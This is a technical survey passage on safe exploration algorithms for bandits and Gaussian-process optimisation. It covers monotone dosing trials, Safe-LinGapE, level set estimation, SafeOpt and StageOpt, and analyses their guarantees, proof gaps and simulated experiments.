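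The upper dose rises by the same rule, with c + ε_safe in place of c. It has certainly crossed the limit once ĝ(a) − ε is at least c.

The table gives an example with a limit of 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a starting dose of 0. Toxicity rises by 0.5 per unit of dose, so the largest safe dose is 2, but the learner does not know this. All estimates happen to be exact.

| Epoch | ε | Lower dose | Its toxicity | Upper dose | Its toxicity |
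|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 1.43 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1.59 | 0.80 | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 2.01 | 1.005 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 2.07 | 1.04 |

The upper dose passes the limit in the fourth epoch, but the learner can't confirm this until the fifth. With a noise variance of 1 and δ = 0.05, the batch used to confirm it contains more than 20,000 patients, all on a dose above the limit.

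The upper dose may now be higher than necessary, which would make the upper bound on the effect too loose. In later epochs the learner therefore searches back towards the limit, starting at the midpoint between the lower and upper doses. If it can't confirm that this dose is at or above the limit, it moves halfway back to the old upper dose and tries again. In the example, the learner lowers the upper dose to 2.04 and raises the lower dose to 1.95 in the sixth epoch. None of the doses it tries exceeds the old upper dose, so toxicity stays within the tolerance.

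At the end of each epoch, the learner eliminates a drug if two conditions hold. Its upper dose must have crossed the limit, and the average effect there plus 2ε must be no higher than some other drug's average effect at its lower dose. The 2ε allows for an error of ε in each average. (In the printed pseudocode, the learner leaves the loop before advancing its counter, so this test would use the dose tried just before the crossing. The proof uses the crossing dose, and a program should too.)

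In the proportional trial, Wang and colleagues criticised other algorithms for finding the largest safe doses of inferior drugs. When only the direction of the dose response is known, their own algorithm also has to find the largest safe dose of every inferior drug, however poor the drug's effect at low doses.

### What a smaller tolerance costs

The general bound on the number of patients is hard to interpret, so Wang and colleagues simplify it in Corollary 2. They assume that near the limit, toxicity rises by at least 1/F per unit of dose, so a large F means a flat toxicity curve. The learner doesn't need to know F. Let D_i(u) be the dose at which drug i reaches toxicity u, let a_i be its starting dose, and let Δ_i be how far its best safe effect falls below the winner's. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of patients is at most log(1/δ) times

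Σ [1 + F³ + (1 + F) · D_i(c)²/ε_safe²] / Δ_i² + Σ [D_i(c + ε_safe − ½) + D_i(c − ½) − 2a_i]

The first sum runs over the losing drugs and the second over all drugs. (The printed corollary leaves log(1/δ) off the second sum, but the proof includes it.)

The factor 1/Δ_i² is the usual number of measurements needed to compare two effects. The factor F³ comes from a flat toxicity curve, which increases both the size and the number of batches. An error of ε in toxicity can shift the estimated dose limit by Fε, and the effect may change by as much, so the learner needs F² times as many patients per batch. It also needs about F times as many batches, because it has further to go in small steps.

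The second sum counts the steps in the first epoch, when the learner moves from the starting dose to near the limit. Each step raises the dose by at least half a unit, so the number of steps grows in proportion to that distance.

The term with ε_safe usually matters most. To confirm that a dose lies between c and c + ε_safe, the learner needs an error well below ε_safe, and the proof guarantees a crossing once ε is about ε_safe/8. Cutting ε_safe from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this term by 100. As ε_safe approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, as it must if the task is impossible for a strictly safe learner.

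However, the form of this term comes partly from a loose step in the proof. The term depends on the square of the largest safe dose, so moving the zero of the dose scale would change the bound without changing the trial. The proof tracks the whole upper dose as the learner searches back, but only its excess over the largest safe dose matters. That excess is at most F·ε_safe when the crossing occurs. Tracking only the excess gives about (1 + F)(F²/Δ_i² + 1/ε_safe²) for each losing drug, so the effects of a small gap and a small tolerance add instead of multiplying. With F = 1, a largest safe dose of 1, and both the gap and the tolerance at 0.1, the term is 400 instead of 20,200, before constants and logarithms.

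Corollary 2 also requires a dose with a toxicity 1.5 units below the limit. It therefore does not apply to the drug experiment that Wang and colleagues use to test the algorithm, because toxicity in that experiment lies between 0 and 1.

### The simulated drug trial

Wang and colleagues simulated trials with 3, 5, 10 and 20 drugs and compared SafeBAI-Monotonic with SafeOpt, the Gaussian process algorithm of Sui and colleagues. Effect and toxicity both followed logistic curves, which are common in research on dose-finding:

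f_i(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ_i a)) and g_i(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a))

The first drug had θ = 0.01 and the others had θ = 10. The toxicity limit was 0.3 and the noise variance was 0.1. On average over 20 runs at each size, SafeBAI-Monotonic needed about half as many drug evaluations as SafeOpt. Both found the best drug in every run.

These parameters do not describe a realistic set of drugs. At a dose of zero, toxicity is already 0.5, so only doses below about −0.85 are safe. The trials started at −3 and had a cap of −0.5. Negative doses could be logarithms of ordinary ones, but the winning drug would still be odd because its effect hardly changes with the dose, rising from 0.493 at the starting dose to 0.498 at the limit. The other drugs respond strongly, but only at doses that are too toxic, and at the limit their effect is about 0.0002.

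The experiment tests the algorithm's search for the limit. The first drug leads by about 0.49 even at the starting dose, so the effects are easy to compare. Most of the difficulty is in proving that no other drug improves sharply before the limit.

Wang and colleagues report that no algorithm gave an unsafe dose in any of their experiments. For SafeBAI-Monotonic, this can only mean that no dose exceeded the tolerance, since the algorithm can't eliminate a drug without reaching the limit. They do not state the tolerance. SafeOpt is designed to stay below the limit, and this stricter rule may explain part of its higher count.

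The experiments also used simplified versions of both algorithms rather than the versions with proven guarantees. SafeBAI-Monotonic used batches that did not grow with the number of earlier batches, and SafeOpt used a fixed confidence width of three standard deviations.

### Monotone hazards in Gaussian process models

In SafeBAI-Monotonic, readings from one drug give no information about another. This wastes data when the choices are similar, as when a doctor looks for the right dose of one drug for patients of different ages. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2022) combines a monotone hazard with a Gaussian process that links such choices.

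Each option in their model consists of a safety variable s between 0 and 1 and the remaining variables x. In the medical example, s is the dose and x describes the patient. The hazard never falls as s rises, but it can vary with x in any way the kernel permits. They also assume that s = 0 is safe for every x.

The unsafe gap is then no longer an obstacle, because the learner can approach any safe option from s = 0 at the same x, and every option on the way is safe. Losalka and Scarlett show that the learner can therefore reach every safe option if the hazard is also continuous.

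The sampling rule becomes simpler too. For each x, the M-SafeUCB algorithm finds the highest s at which the top of the confidence band equals the limit. It then measures the most uncertain of these (x, s) pairs. Unlike SafeOpt, it needs no separate step to identify measurements that might enlarge the safe set.

M-SafeUCB uses one function as both reward and hazard, so the best setting for each x is the highest safe one. This fits an early trial meant to find the largest tolerable dose for each kind of patient. The goal is to map the safe region so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the map includes no unsafe option and omits a safe one only if its hazard is within ε of the limit.

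Choosing between drugs requires separate functions for effect and toxicity, and the missing upper bound then becomes a problem again. In *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, Losalka and Scarlett (2024) assume that the learner also knows the fastest rate at which the reward can grow with s and the slowest rate at which the hazard must grow. This lets them solve the problem without exceeding the limit. They argue that requirements of this kind cannot be avoided in general.

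This helps with the drug whose effect is 0.4 and whose rival's is 0.6. Suppose the highest certified dose is 0.98, where the confidence band is 0.96 to 1.00 for toxicity and 0.38 to 0.42 for effect. If toxicity rises by at least 0.5 per unit of dose, it must reach the limit within (1 − 0.96)/0.5 = 0.08 units. If the effect rises by at most 1 per unit, it can't exceed 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50 at any safe dose above 0.98. Once the learner has also shown that the effect is below 0.6 at all lower doses, it can eliminate the drug. These two assumptions about slope rule out the steep climb in effect and the levelling off in toxicity from the earlier example.

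Their algorithm, M-SafeOpt, uses this bound to discard values of x. It also stops raising s at any x where a higher setting couldn't beat the best certified reward. An error in either growth rate could make M-SafeOpt discard the best option but would not cause an unsafe measurement, because only the upper confidence bound on the hazard determines which settings are permitted. In SafeBAI-Monotonic, by contrast, the assumed growth rate sets the size of each dose increase, so an underestimate could cause an overdose beyond the tolerance.

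M-SafeOpt also doesn't need efficacy to rise with the dose. Losalka and Scarlett note that it often doesn't rise, especially when patients take drugs in combination. If a drug works best at a moderate dose, its effect at the toxicity limit is not an upper bound on its best safe effect, so SafeBAI-Monotonic could eliminate the best drug.

Losalka and Scarlett prove a bound on M-SafeOpt's regret, the total reward it loses while it runs. The bound is proportional to 1 plus the ratio of the two growth rates, which would be 3 in the example above. It doesn't bound the number of measurements needed to identify the best drug, and the algorithm has no stopping rule, so the result isn't directly comparable with Corollary 2.

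Losalka and Scarlett also simulated a trial of two drugs in combination, in which efficacy peaked at intermediate doses. M-SafeOpt gave no unsafe dose, and its average regret kept falling. A version of SafeOpt with separate reward and hazard functions kept trying poor doses near the safety boundary, and a purely exploratory method kept trying poor doses throughout the safe region. But both methods did well when judged only by the best dose of the first drug that they found for each dose of the second. The main benefit of M-SafeOpt in this experiment was better treatment during the trial.

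## Options that share information through a linear model

Shang and colleagues study safe identification in a linear model, where sampling one option can also give information about others, unlike sampling a drug in the dosing trials. Each option is a vector x of d known numbers, with reward θᵀx and hazard φᵀx. The learner doesn't know θ or φ, but each sample gives it noisy measurements of the option's reward and hazard.

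As in the proportional dosing trial, the learner can use an option at a reduced level a between 0 and 1. This shrinks the reward to aθᵀx and the hazard to aφᵀx but leaves the noise unchanged. An option that is unsafe at full level therefore has a largest safe level, c/φᵀx. (Shang and colleagues write the hazard as a negative signal that must stay above a negative threshold, and they call the level γ.)

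### When the dangerous option is the most informative

Shang and colleagues test their algorithm on a problem adapted from a 2014 paper by Soare, Lazaric and Munos. In the three-dimensional version, θ = (2, 0, 0), φ = (0, 1, 0) and the limit is c = 0.5.

| Option | Vector | Reward | Hazard | Largest safe level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
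| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0.995, 0.100, 0) | 1.99 | 0.10 | 1 |

The difficulty is telling option 1 from option 4, whose rewards differ by only 0.01. Their vectors differ by 0.005 in the first coordinate and 0.100 in the second, so the learner mainly needs to know the second coordinate of θ, which it can measure directly by sampling option 2. The best plan takes about 95% of its readings from option 2 and the rest from option 1. A learner that sampled only options 1 and 4 would need 364 times as many readings for the same precision.

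Option 2 has no reward and could never be the answer. At full level, its hazard is twice the limit. BESIDE also uses a linear model but doesn't restrict sampling to safe levels, so it could measure option 2 at full level. A safe learner can't go above a level of 0.5, where it needs 3.8 times as many readings for the same precision. At a level of 0.2, it needs 23 times as many.

### How Safe-LinGapE works

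Safe-LinGapE is a safe version of LinGapE, an algorithm for ordinary linear best-arm identification that Xu, Honda and Sugiyama published in 2018. The learner knows one level a₀ at which every option is safe. It also knows upper bounds on the lengths of the vectors x, θ and φ, which it needs for its confidence intervals. It then proceeds as follows:

1. In a forced-exploration phase of T rounds, it picks options uniformly at random and samples them all at level a₀.
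2. It estimates φ by least squares and computes the top of the confidence interval for each option's hazard at full level, φ̂ᵀx + β√(xᵀA⁻¹x). If this is at most c, the learner certifies the option at full level. Otherwise, the certified level â is c divided by this upper bound.
3. It replaces each option x with the scaled option âx.
4. In each later round, it finds the scaled option with the highest estimated reward and the rival that could still beat it by most. It then samples the scaled option that best reduces the uncertainty about the difference between them.
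5. It stops when the rival can be better by at most ε, and recommends the leader at its certified level.

The information in a reading grows with the square of the level, so the learner never uses an option below its certified level in the second phase. This also makes forced exploration inefficient. In the test problem, a₀ is 0.2, so 200 forced readings of option 2 give only as much information as 8 readings at full level.

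The factor β sets the width of the intervals. It equals R√(d log((1 + T)/δ′)) + D for vectors of length at most 1 and the regularisation used in the test. Here R is the standard deviation of the noise in the hazard readings, D is the bound on the length of φ, and δ′ is the permitted error probability. In the test, R is 0.1, δ′ is 0.001 and T is 800. If D is 1, then β is 1.64, and after the forced phase the learner would certify option 2 at a level of about a third, although 0.5 is safe.

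### What a low certified level does to the answer

Caution about safety can lead the learner to recommend the wrong option. Suppose the best option earns 1.0 at its largest safe level, but the learner has certified it at only 90% of that level, where it earns 0.90. A harmless option that earns 0.95 then looks better, so the learner recommends it. Extra readings in the second phase don't fix this mistake, because they only confirm that 0.95 exceeds 0.90.

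Proposition 6 of Shang and colleagues limits the loss. Let x* be the best safe option, r* its reward at full level, a* its largest safe level and â* its certified level. With probability at least 1 − δ_r, the recommended option's reward falls below the best safe reward by at most

(1 − â*/a*) · r* + ε

The first term is proportional to the shortfall in the certified level, and the second is the usual tolerance. In the example above, if a* is 0.5 and r* is 2, the first term is 0.2. The proof gives a tighter value, (a* − â*) · r*, which is 0.1.

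The proposition also promises that every sample is safe, jointly with probability 1 − δ_s, provided that

δ′ ≤ (δ_s − δ_r) / ((1 − δ_r)(K + C))

where K + C is a high-probability bound on the number of rounds in the second phase. This condition is awkward. It requires δ_s to be larger than δ_r, so the user must accept a higher probability of a safety violation than of a wrong recommendation. It also fails in the test, where δ′ is 0.001 and the second phase lasts thousands of rounds, because δ_s would have to exceed 1.

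The learner doesn't need the condition in Proposition 6, because all the certified levels come from a single confidence region for φ. If φ lies in that region, every option is safe at its certified level, however often the learner samples it. The forced phase is safe by assumption, so the whole experiment is safe with probability at least 1 − δ′. The condition comes from a union bound over rounds that all succeed or fail together, like the 500 patients who received the same dose.

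### How long the forced phase has to last

To keep the total error within ε, the forced phase must make the first term of Proposition 6 small. Theorem 7 splits ε equally between this term and the stopping rule. When the best option is unsafe at full level, the required length of the forced phase follows in three steps.

After T forced rounds, the half-width w of the interval for that option's hazard is at most about β‖x*‖/(a₀√(κT)). Here ‖x*‖ is the length of the option's vector, and κ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over the options. κ measures how well the options cover the direction they cover worst.

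The estimated hazard can exceed the true hazard at full level, h* = φᵀx*, by up to w, so the upper bound is at most h* + 2w. The certified level is therefore at least a fraction h*/(h* + 2w) of the largest safe level.

Requiring the loss to be at most ε/2 then gives the length condition:

√T ≥ (2β‖x*‖ / (a₀h*√κ)) · (2â*r*/ε − 1)

The argument is exact if a* replaces â*. For small ε, the length grows as 1/ε² and as 1/a₀², ignoring the slow growth of β.

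(This is the form derived in the appendix, with the sign of the hazard adjusted. The theorem in the main text leaves the eigenvalue outside the square root, which would make the length grow as 1/a₀⁴. Its correction for random sampling also makes the eigenvalue term negative in every problem. A learner that samples the options in rotation doesn't need this correction.)

Suppose the options are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, so that each option's hazard can be estimated only from its own readings. At full level, the best option has a reward of 1 and a hazard of 1. The limit is 0.5, and β is fixed at 0.5.

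| Known safe level a₀ | ε | Forced readings per option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 2,025 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 9,025 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 8,100 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 36,100 |

Halving the known level quadruples the length. Halving ε raises it by a factor of about 4.5, which approaches 4 as ε shrinks.

Much of this length comes from taking all the forced readings at the lowest level. In the third row, the learner could instead take 100 readings at 0.1 to certify a level of 0.25, then 256 at 0.25 to certify 0.4, and then 507 at 0.4 to certify 0.45, the level needed for ε = 0.1. That makes 863 readings per option instead of 8,100, and all of them are safe if the confidence region is right. SafeBAI-Linear raises the level in stages like this.

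### The test against a learner that ignores safety

Shang and colleagues compared Safe-LinGapE with ordinary LinGapE on the four-option problem. The reward noise had a standard deviation of 1, δ_r was 0.001, and both methods had a forced phase of 200 rounds per option. The results are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Stopping time | Unsafe samples |
|---|---|---|
| LinGapE | 1,914.7 | 93.5% |
| Safe-LinGapE | 4,254.2 | 0.0% |

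Safe-LinGapE took 2.2 times as long and never sampled unsafely. The 93.5% is close to the 95% that the ideal plan would spend on option 2, the only option that is unsafe at full level. An algorithm that ignores safety can behave this badly on this problem, but the problem was built so that the most informative option breaks the limit.

Shang and colleagues do not state whether the stopping times include the 800 forced rounds. Their pseudocode counts rounds from the start of the forced phase, which suggests that the stopping times include them. If so, 93.5% can't be the unsafe share of all LinGapE's rounds. Only 1,114.7 rounds would remain after the forced phase, and even if all of these and the 200 forced samples of option 2 were unsafe, the share would be 69%. Either the stopping times leave out the forced rounds, or the percentage covers only the second phase.

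The second phase of Safe-LinGapE was 3.1 times as long as LinGapE's if the times include the forced rounds, and 2.2 times as long if they don't. In the latter case, the ratio of the full totals falls to 1.9. Both second-phase ratios are below the 3.8 expected from a learner that measures option 2 at its largest safe level. Chance may explain part of this gap, but Shang and colleagues do not report how much the ten runs varied.

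Another possible reason is that caution made the comparison easier. With D = 1, the upper bound on option 4's hazard after the forced phase would average about 0.49, and noise would push it above the limit of 0.5 in about a third of runs. A bound of 0.505 would reduce option 4's certified level to 0.99 and its reward to 1.97. This would triple the gap to option 1, so the learner could stop sooner.

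The difference of about 2,340 rounds is due to the weaker readings from option 2 in the second phase. It doesn't measure the extra rounds that the theory attributes to forced exploration, because both methods had forced phases of the same length.

The experiment doesn't test the shortfall term in Proposition 6 well either. The best option has no hazard, so its largest safe level is 1, and the learner can certify that level as soon as its upper bound falls to 0.5. Also, ε equals the reward difference between options 1 and 4, so recommending either at full level would count as correct.

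In further tests, the stopping times of both methods grew roughly linearly with the number of dimensions, and Safe-LinGapE remained as safe as in the earlier tests. A longer forced phase brought the certified level of option 2 closer to its true value.

### What remains unsolved

A user cannot calculate the length of the forced phase in Theorem 7 before the experiment, because it depends on the best option's reward, hazard and safe level. Shang and colleagues write that the phase lasts until the best safe option lies in the certified set, but the learner can't observe when this happens. The learner could instead use its confidence intervals to work out how much each option might still gain from a higher level, and continue the phase until no plausible winner could gain more than ε/2. Shang and colleagues do not analyse such a rule.

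Their analysis also freezes the certified levels after the forced phase. They report that updating the levels during the second phase shortens the experiment in practice. These updates would not weaken the safety guarantee, because the confidence region holds simultaneously at all times. However, the analysis does not bound the number of samples when the scaled options keep changing.

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019), from which Shang and colleagues took the idea of a safe level, already gives a regret bound for an algorithm called Safe-LUCB. The algorithm first samples at random from a restricted set of safe actions, then enlarges its estimate of the safe set while it collects reward. The regret bound does not establish how many samples are needed to identify the best option.

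Shang and colleagues give no lower bound, so their results don't show whether a better algorithm could avoid most of the forced phase. The factor of 3.8 in the test problem partly answers this for a learner that relies on the same comparison, because it would apply even if the learner knew every safe level in advance. The factor doesn't include the readings needed to find those levels.

No work from 2024 to 2026 appears to have removed these limits for a learner that must sample safely. The closest results on linear models allow unsafe samples. For example, Bian and Tan's fixed-budget algorithm reserves a share t^(−1/4) of its sampling in round t for a plan that narrows the widest interval over all the options it can measure. The plan does not check whether those options are safe, and its share is still 10% in round 10,000.

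In *Safely Optimal*, Das, Azize and Basu prove lower bounds for finding a safe, nearly optimal policy in linear bandits with several unknown constraints. Their algorithm, PRUNE, matches these bounds as δ shrinks. They show that finding the exact optimum is statistically unstable, a problem Das and Basu had illustrated earlier with a three-option example. Changing a constraint by 0.005 moved the optimal policy and sharply increased the number of samples needed. Allowing a tolerance ε avoids this instability.

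The guarantees in *Safely Optimal* apply to the recommended policy, not to the samples taken to find it. Like the lower bound for the dosing trial, its bounds therefore leave out the sampling needed to start at a low level and certify higher ones.

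## Mapping a safe region with Gaussian processes

The dosing trials and Safe-LinGapE work only if the hazard is linear or always rises with the dose. Many hazards are neither. For example, an engine may vibrate badly at some speeds but run smoothly at higher and lower ones. The learner can model such a hazard with a Gaussian process. It has to find where the safe region ends before it can look for the best setting inside it, though sometimes the goal is only to map the region.

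### Sorting points by a threshold

Level set estimation uses noisy measurements to sort points by whether an unknown function exceeds a threshold there. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, describe a mobile sensor that maps where the chlorophyll in a lake exceeds a threshold set by experts, to warn of algal bloom. *An (ϵ,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) considers engineers who use techniques such as X-ray diffraction to look for defective areas in refined materials. In both cases, measuring a point on the wrong side of the threshold does no harm.

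For a hazard g with limit c, let u(x) be the top of the confidence band at x and l(x) the bottom. The algorithm of Gotovos and colleagues, called LSE, keeps a list of unsorted points and repeats two steps:

1. It labels x unsafe if l(x) + ε > c, and otherwise safe if u(x) − ε ≤ c. Labels are permanent.
2. Among the remaining points, it measures the one with the highest ambiguity, which is the smaller of u(x) − c and c − l(x).

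The learner stops when the list is empty. With probability at least 1 − δ, every label is then correct for some limit within ε of c, so a point labelled safe may have a hazard as high as c + ε. Anyone who uses the map for safety can run the algorithm with c − ε in place of c. *Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, 2016) offers another solution by defining accuracy differently. Its learner returns three groups of points: those above the threshold, those below it, and a doubtful group within ε/2 of it.

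The threshold can also be set relative to the function's unknown maximum, for example at 90% of it. Gotovos and colleagues extend LSE to this case, and *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* (2021) covers both kinds of threshold. A safety limit is known in advance, so a fixed threshold is enough here.

### Where the most ambiguous points lie

If the band is m(x) ± βσ(x), the ambiguity of x is βσ(x) − |m(x) − c|. It is high where the learner is very uncertain and where the estimate m(x) is close to the limit c, and both are poor places for a safe learner to measure.

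In this example, the settings lie on a line from x = 0 upwards, the limit is 1 and the true hazard is 0.5 + 0.4x, so settings up to 1.25 are safe. As in the first example of a confidence band, the kernel is squared exponential with a lengthscale of 1, β is 2, and 100 readings at x = 0 average 0.5. Each reading has a noise variance of 1. The ambiguity is then 0.39 at x = 0.5 and 0.89 at x = 1. It peaks at 1.06 near x = 1.68 and stays at about 1 beyond that. LSE would therefore measure next at 1.68, where the true hazard is 1.17, above the limit.

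Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) report the same behaviour in *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes*. In their simulations, LSE's ambiguity was high almost everywhere at first because the learner was uncertain almost everywhere, and the early samples were widely scattered.

Later, when the band is about equally wide at all unsorted points, the ambiguity is highest where m(x) = c. Under the model, such a point is as likely to be unsafe as safe, so a learner that follows the boundary closely will take roughly half of its late measurements at unsafe points.

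### Growing the certified set

The safe version of the task allows the learner to measure only where the top of the band is at or below the limit. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, study robots that have to explore places with unknown obstacles. Their learner keeps two estimates of the safe region:

- the pessimistic set, where u(x) ≤ c, which contains only safe points;
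- the optimistic set, where l(x) ≤ c, which contains every safe point.

Both statements hold with high probability. The learner intersects each new band with the earlier ones, so the pessimistic set can only grow and the optimistic set can only shrink, with the true safe region always between them.

In the example, the learner can expand the pessimistic set by taking 100 readings at its edge, recomputing the band, and moving to the new edge. The table assumes that each average equals the true hazard.

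| Step | 100 readings at | Average reading | Certified afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 to 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0 to 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0 to 0.63 |

Before the third step, the band at x = 0.46 was 0.61 ± 0.38, so its top was just below the limit. The readings narrowed it to 0.67 ± 0.18 and also narrowed the band further out, so the learner could certify another 0.17 units. The steps become shorter because the rising hazard leaves less room between the estimate and the limit.

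The optimistic set has not shrunk. At x = 1.5 the hazard is 1.1, but the band there runs from −0.86 to 1.88, so the learner cannot classify this setting as unsafe. LSE would classify it by measuring nearby. A safe learner usually can't measure there, so its map marks a safe region and leaves most of the rest undecided.

In Prajapat and colleagues' method, the learner may measure at any point in the pessimistic set where the band is at least ε wide from bottom to top, and it stops when no such point remains. Earlier methods required measuring at the most uncertain point, which a robot may be unable to reach directly.

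When this learner stops, it has certified every point that it could reach from the seed along a path with a hazard of at most c − ε. The band is continuous in x, so its top equals c at any edge of the pessimistic set. The band is less than ε wide there, so the true hazard at the edge is above c − ε, and no such path can cross it. In the example with ε = 0.1, the map would extend at least to x = 1.0. This takes far more readings than the first three steps, because a single setting needs about 1,600 readings to narrow its band below 0.1, although neighbouring settings share some of them.

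### A stricter test that includes the noise

Zanette and colleagues add a safe variant of their method in an appendix. They note that in experiments on people, a measurement on the wrong side of the threshold could kill a patient. Their learner may measure x only if

m(x) + κ√(σ(x)² + s²) < c

where s² is the noise variance and κ sets how cautious the learner is. The usual test has σ(x) in place of the square root. With the noise included, the test limits the probability that the next reading exceeds the limit, even if the average hazard is safe.

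The right test depends on what causes the noise. If readings vary because patients react differently, a high reading means a patient has been harmed, and the stricter test is appropriate. If they vary because the instrument is inaccurate, the stricter test rules out settings for no reason. In the example above, with κ = 2, it would rule out every setting on the line. Even if the learner knew the hazard at x = 0 was exactly 0.5, the left-hand side would be 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. More readings don't help, because they reduce σ(x) but not s².

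The test applies to each measurement separately, so with a fixed κ it gives per-sample safety. For joint safety, κ would have to grow with the number of measurements.

### How SafeOpt combines mapping and optimising

A learner that wants the best setting has two reasons to measure a point. The point may be the best one, or measuring it may open up new settings. SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, keeps a set for each purpose inside the certified set. With separate functions for reward and hazard, and a hazard that changes by at most L per unit of distance, the three sets are:

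- The certified set S contains x if u(x′) + L·d(x′, x) ≤ c for some x′ that was already in S.
- The possible maximisers M are the points of S whose upper confidence bound on reward is at least as high as the best lower bound in S.
- The expanders G are the points x of S for which l(x) + L·d(x, x′) ≤ c for some x′ outside S. If the hazard at x turned out to be as low as the band allows, the learner could certify x′.

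In each round, the learner measures the point in M or G with the widest confidence band. Measuring in G eventually enlarges S or shows that it cannot grow, and measuring in M narrows down the best setting. When S grows, M and G may grow again.

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that has no expanders and always measures the certified point with the highest upper confidence bound on reward. The simpler method was also safe, but on average it ended further from the best reachable value. In their problem the same function measures both reward and safety, so points at the edge of the safe region have low rewards. The simpler method sometimes did not measure these points and got stuck at a local optimum.

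Measuring an expander may never let the learner certify a new setting. Suppose the hazard is 1.25 − 0.25|x − 5|, as in the earlier example with an unsafe gap, with only whole-number settings, a limit of 1 and L = 0.5. The learner can certify 0, 1 and 2. To certify 3, it would need the top of the band at 2 to be at most 0.5, but the true hazard there is exactly 0.5. The bottom of the band stays below 0.5, so setting 2 remains an expander however often the learner measures it. The learner therefore needs an accuracy ε at which it stops trying to expand from a setting.

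SafeOpt can also certify a point if the top of the Gaussian process band there is below the limit, as in the line example, which makes it less dependent on the Lipschitz constant. Sui and colleagues write that in practice a user can drop the Lipschitz test.

### StageOpt separates the two tasks

SafeOpt compares the width of a hazard band with the width of a reward band, which makes little sense if one is in degrees and the other in newtons. If the reward varies ten times as much as the hazard, the reward bands are usually wider, and the learner tends to measure possible maximisers rather than points that could expand the safe region.

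Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) avoid this comparison in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. In the first stage of their algorithm, StageOpt, the learner measures only expanders, always picking the one with the widest hazard band. In the second stage, it uses any standard method to look for the highest reward inside the certified set. The two stages can use different measurements. In a clinical trial, for example, the first stage could ask patients only about comfort. The disadvantage is that the learner maps the whole reachable region, including parts where the reward is clearly poor.

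In simulations, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues made the hazard vary a tenth as much as the reward and gave each method 100 measurements. They ran each of 30 combinations of functions from 10 seeds. StageOpt expanded the safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and found a good setting sooner, though the two performed similarly in the simplest case, with a single hazard.

They also used StageOpt to choose patterns of spinal cord stimulation for a tetraplegic patient, in 564 trials over ten weeks. The algorithm sampled no unsafe patterns, and after about 400 trials the fitted utility exceeded that of the physicians' best choice. This is encouraging evidence of safety but weaker evidence that the patterns were good, because there was only one patient. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues also acknowledge that their model assumes the patient's condition and response do not improve over time. If they did, later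 patterns would look better than they were.

### What the learner knows when it stops

A bandit learner stops when its data rule out every alternative in which a different option is best. The guarantee covers all the options, and the learner can check this stopping condition from its own data.

Sui and colleagues also suggest a stopping condition for SafeOpt that the learner can check. The learner stops when no point in M or G has a confidence band wider than ε, and recommends the certified point with the highest lower confidence bound on reward. With high probability, that point's reward is within ε of the best in the reachable safe set.

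The condition needs a small correction because all the bands may be narrow enough while the certified set is still growing. SafeOpt updates the set once per measurement, and newly certified points can certify others only at the next update. The learner should first repeat the update without measuring until the set stops changing.

Even then, the guarantee covers only settings the learner can reach safely. Beyond these, the confidence band may still allow for a setting that is safe and has a higher reward, but the learner can't test it as it could in a bandit problem. A stopping rule based only on the learner's own measurements therefore generally can't show that the learner has found the best safe setting.

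StageOpt's theorems instead give a length for each stage. The first length depends on the size of the reachable region, which the learner does not know. The learner could use the total number of settings as an upper limit, but that would make the stage far too long. In their simulations, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues ended the first stage when the region had not grown for 10 measurements, or after 80 at most. A pause of 10 is weak evidence that the region has stopped growing, since each expansion in the line example took 100 readings. In the clinical study, the judgement came from the physicians, who were confident that the patient's whole safe region had been reached at some point between 300 and 400 trials.

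A user can calculate the length of the second stage in advance from the noise, the kernel and the assumed bounds. The proof shows that the average reward during this stage is at most ζ below the best in the certified region, where ζ is a tolerance the user chooses. At least one sampled setting is therefore within ζ of the best. The theorem does not identify which one, but the setting with the highest lower confidence bound is also within ζ of the best.

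### Four bounds on the number of measurements

The bounds for these algorithms depend on the maximum information gain γ_n, which is the largest possible mutual information, in nats, between n noisy readings and a function drawn from the Gaussian process. γ_n is small for smooth functions because neighbouring readings largely repeat one another. For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, γ_n grows as (log n)^(d+1).

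In all four bounds, the band is m(x) ± βσ(x), the prior variance is at most 1, and C = 8/log(1 + 1/s²). (Except for the one on StageOpt, the papers write β for the square of this multiplier, so their formulas show β instead of β².)

**Level set estimation with free sampling.** LSE labels every point after at most T measurements, where T is the smallest positive integer with

T / (β_T² γ_T) ≥ C / (4ε²)

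**SafeOpt.** The recommended setting is within ε of the best in the reachable set from t\* measurements onwards, where t\* is the smallest positive integer with

t\* / (β_t\*² γ_t\*) ≥ C (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε²

Here |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of settings the learner could certify from the seed if it could measure hazards exactly.

StageOpt's bound for the expansion stage is the same as SafeOpt's, except that with J hazards it uses the information gain from J·t\* readings.

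**Safe guaranteed exploration.** Theorem 1 of Prajapat and colleagues bounds the number of measurements until every band in the pessimistic set is narrower than ε. It is at most n\*, the largest integer with

n\* / (β_n\*² γ_n\*) ≤ C / ε²

In the last three, every measurement is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, jointly with the bound.

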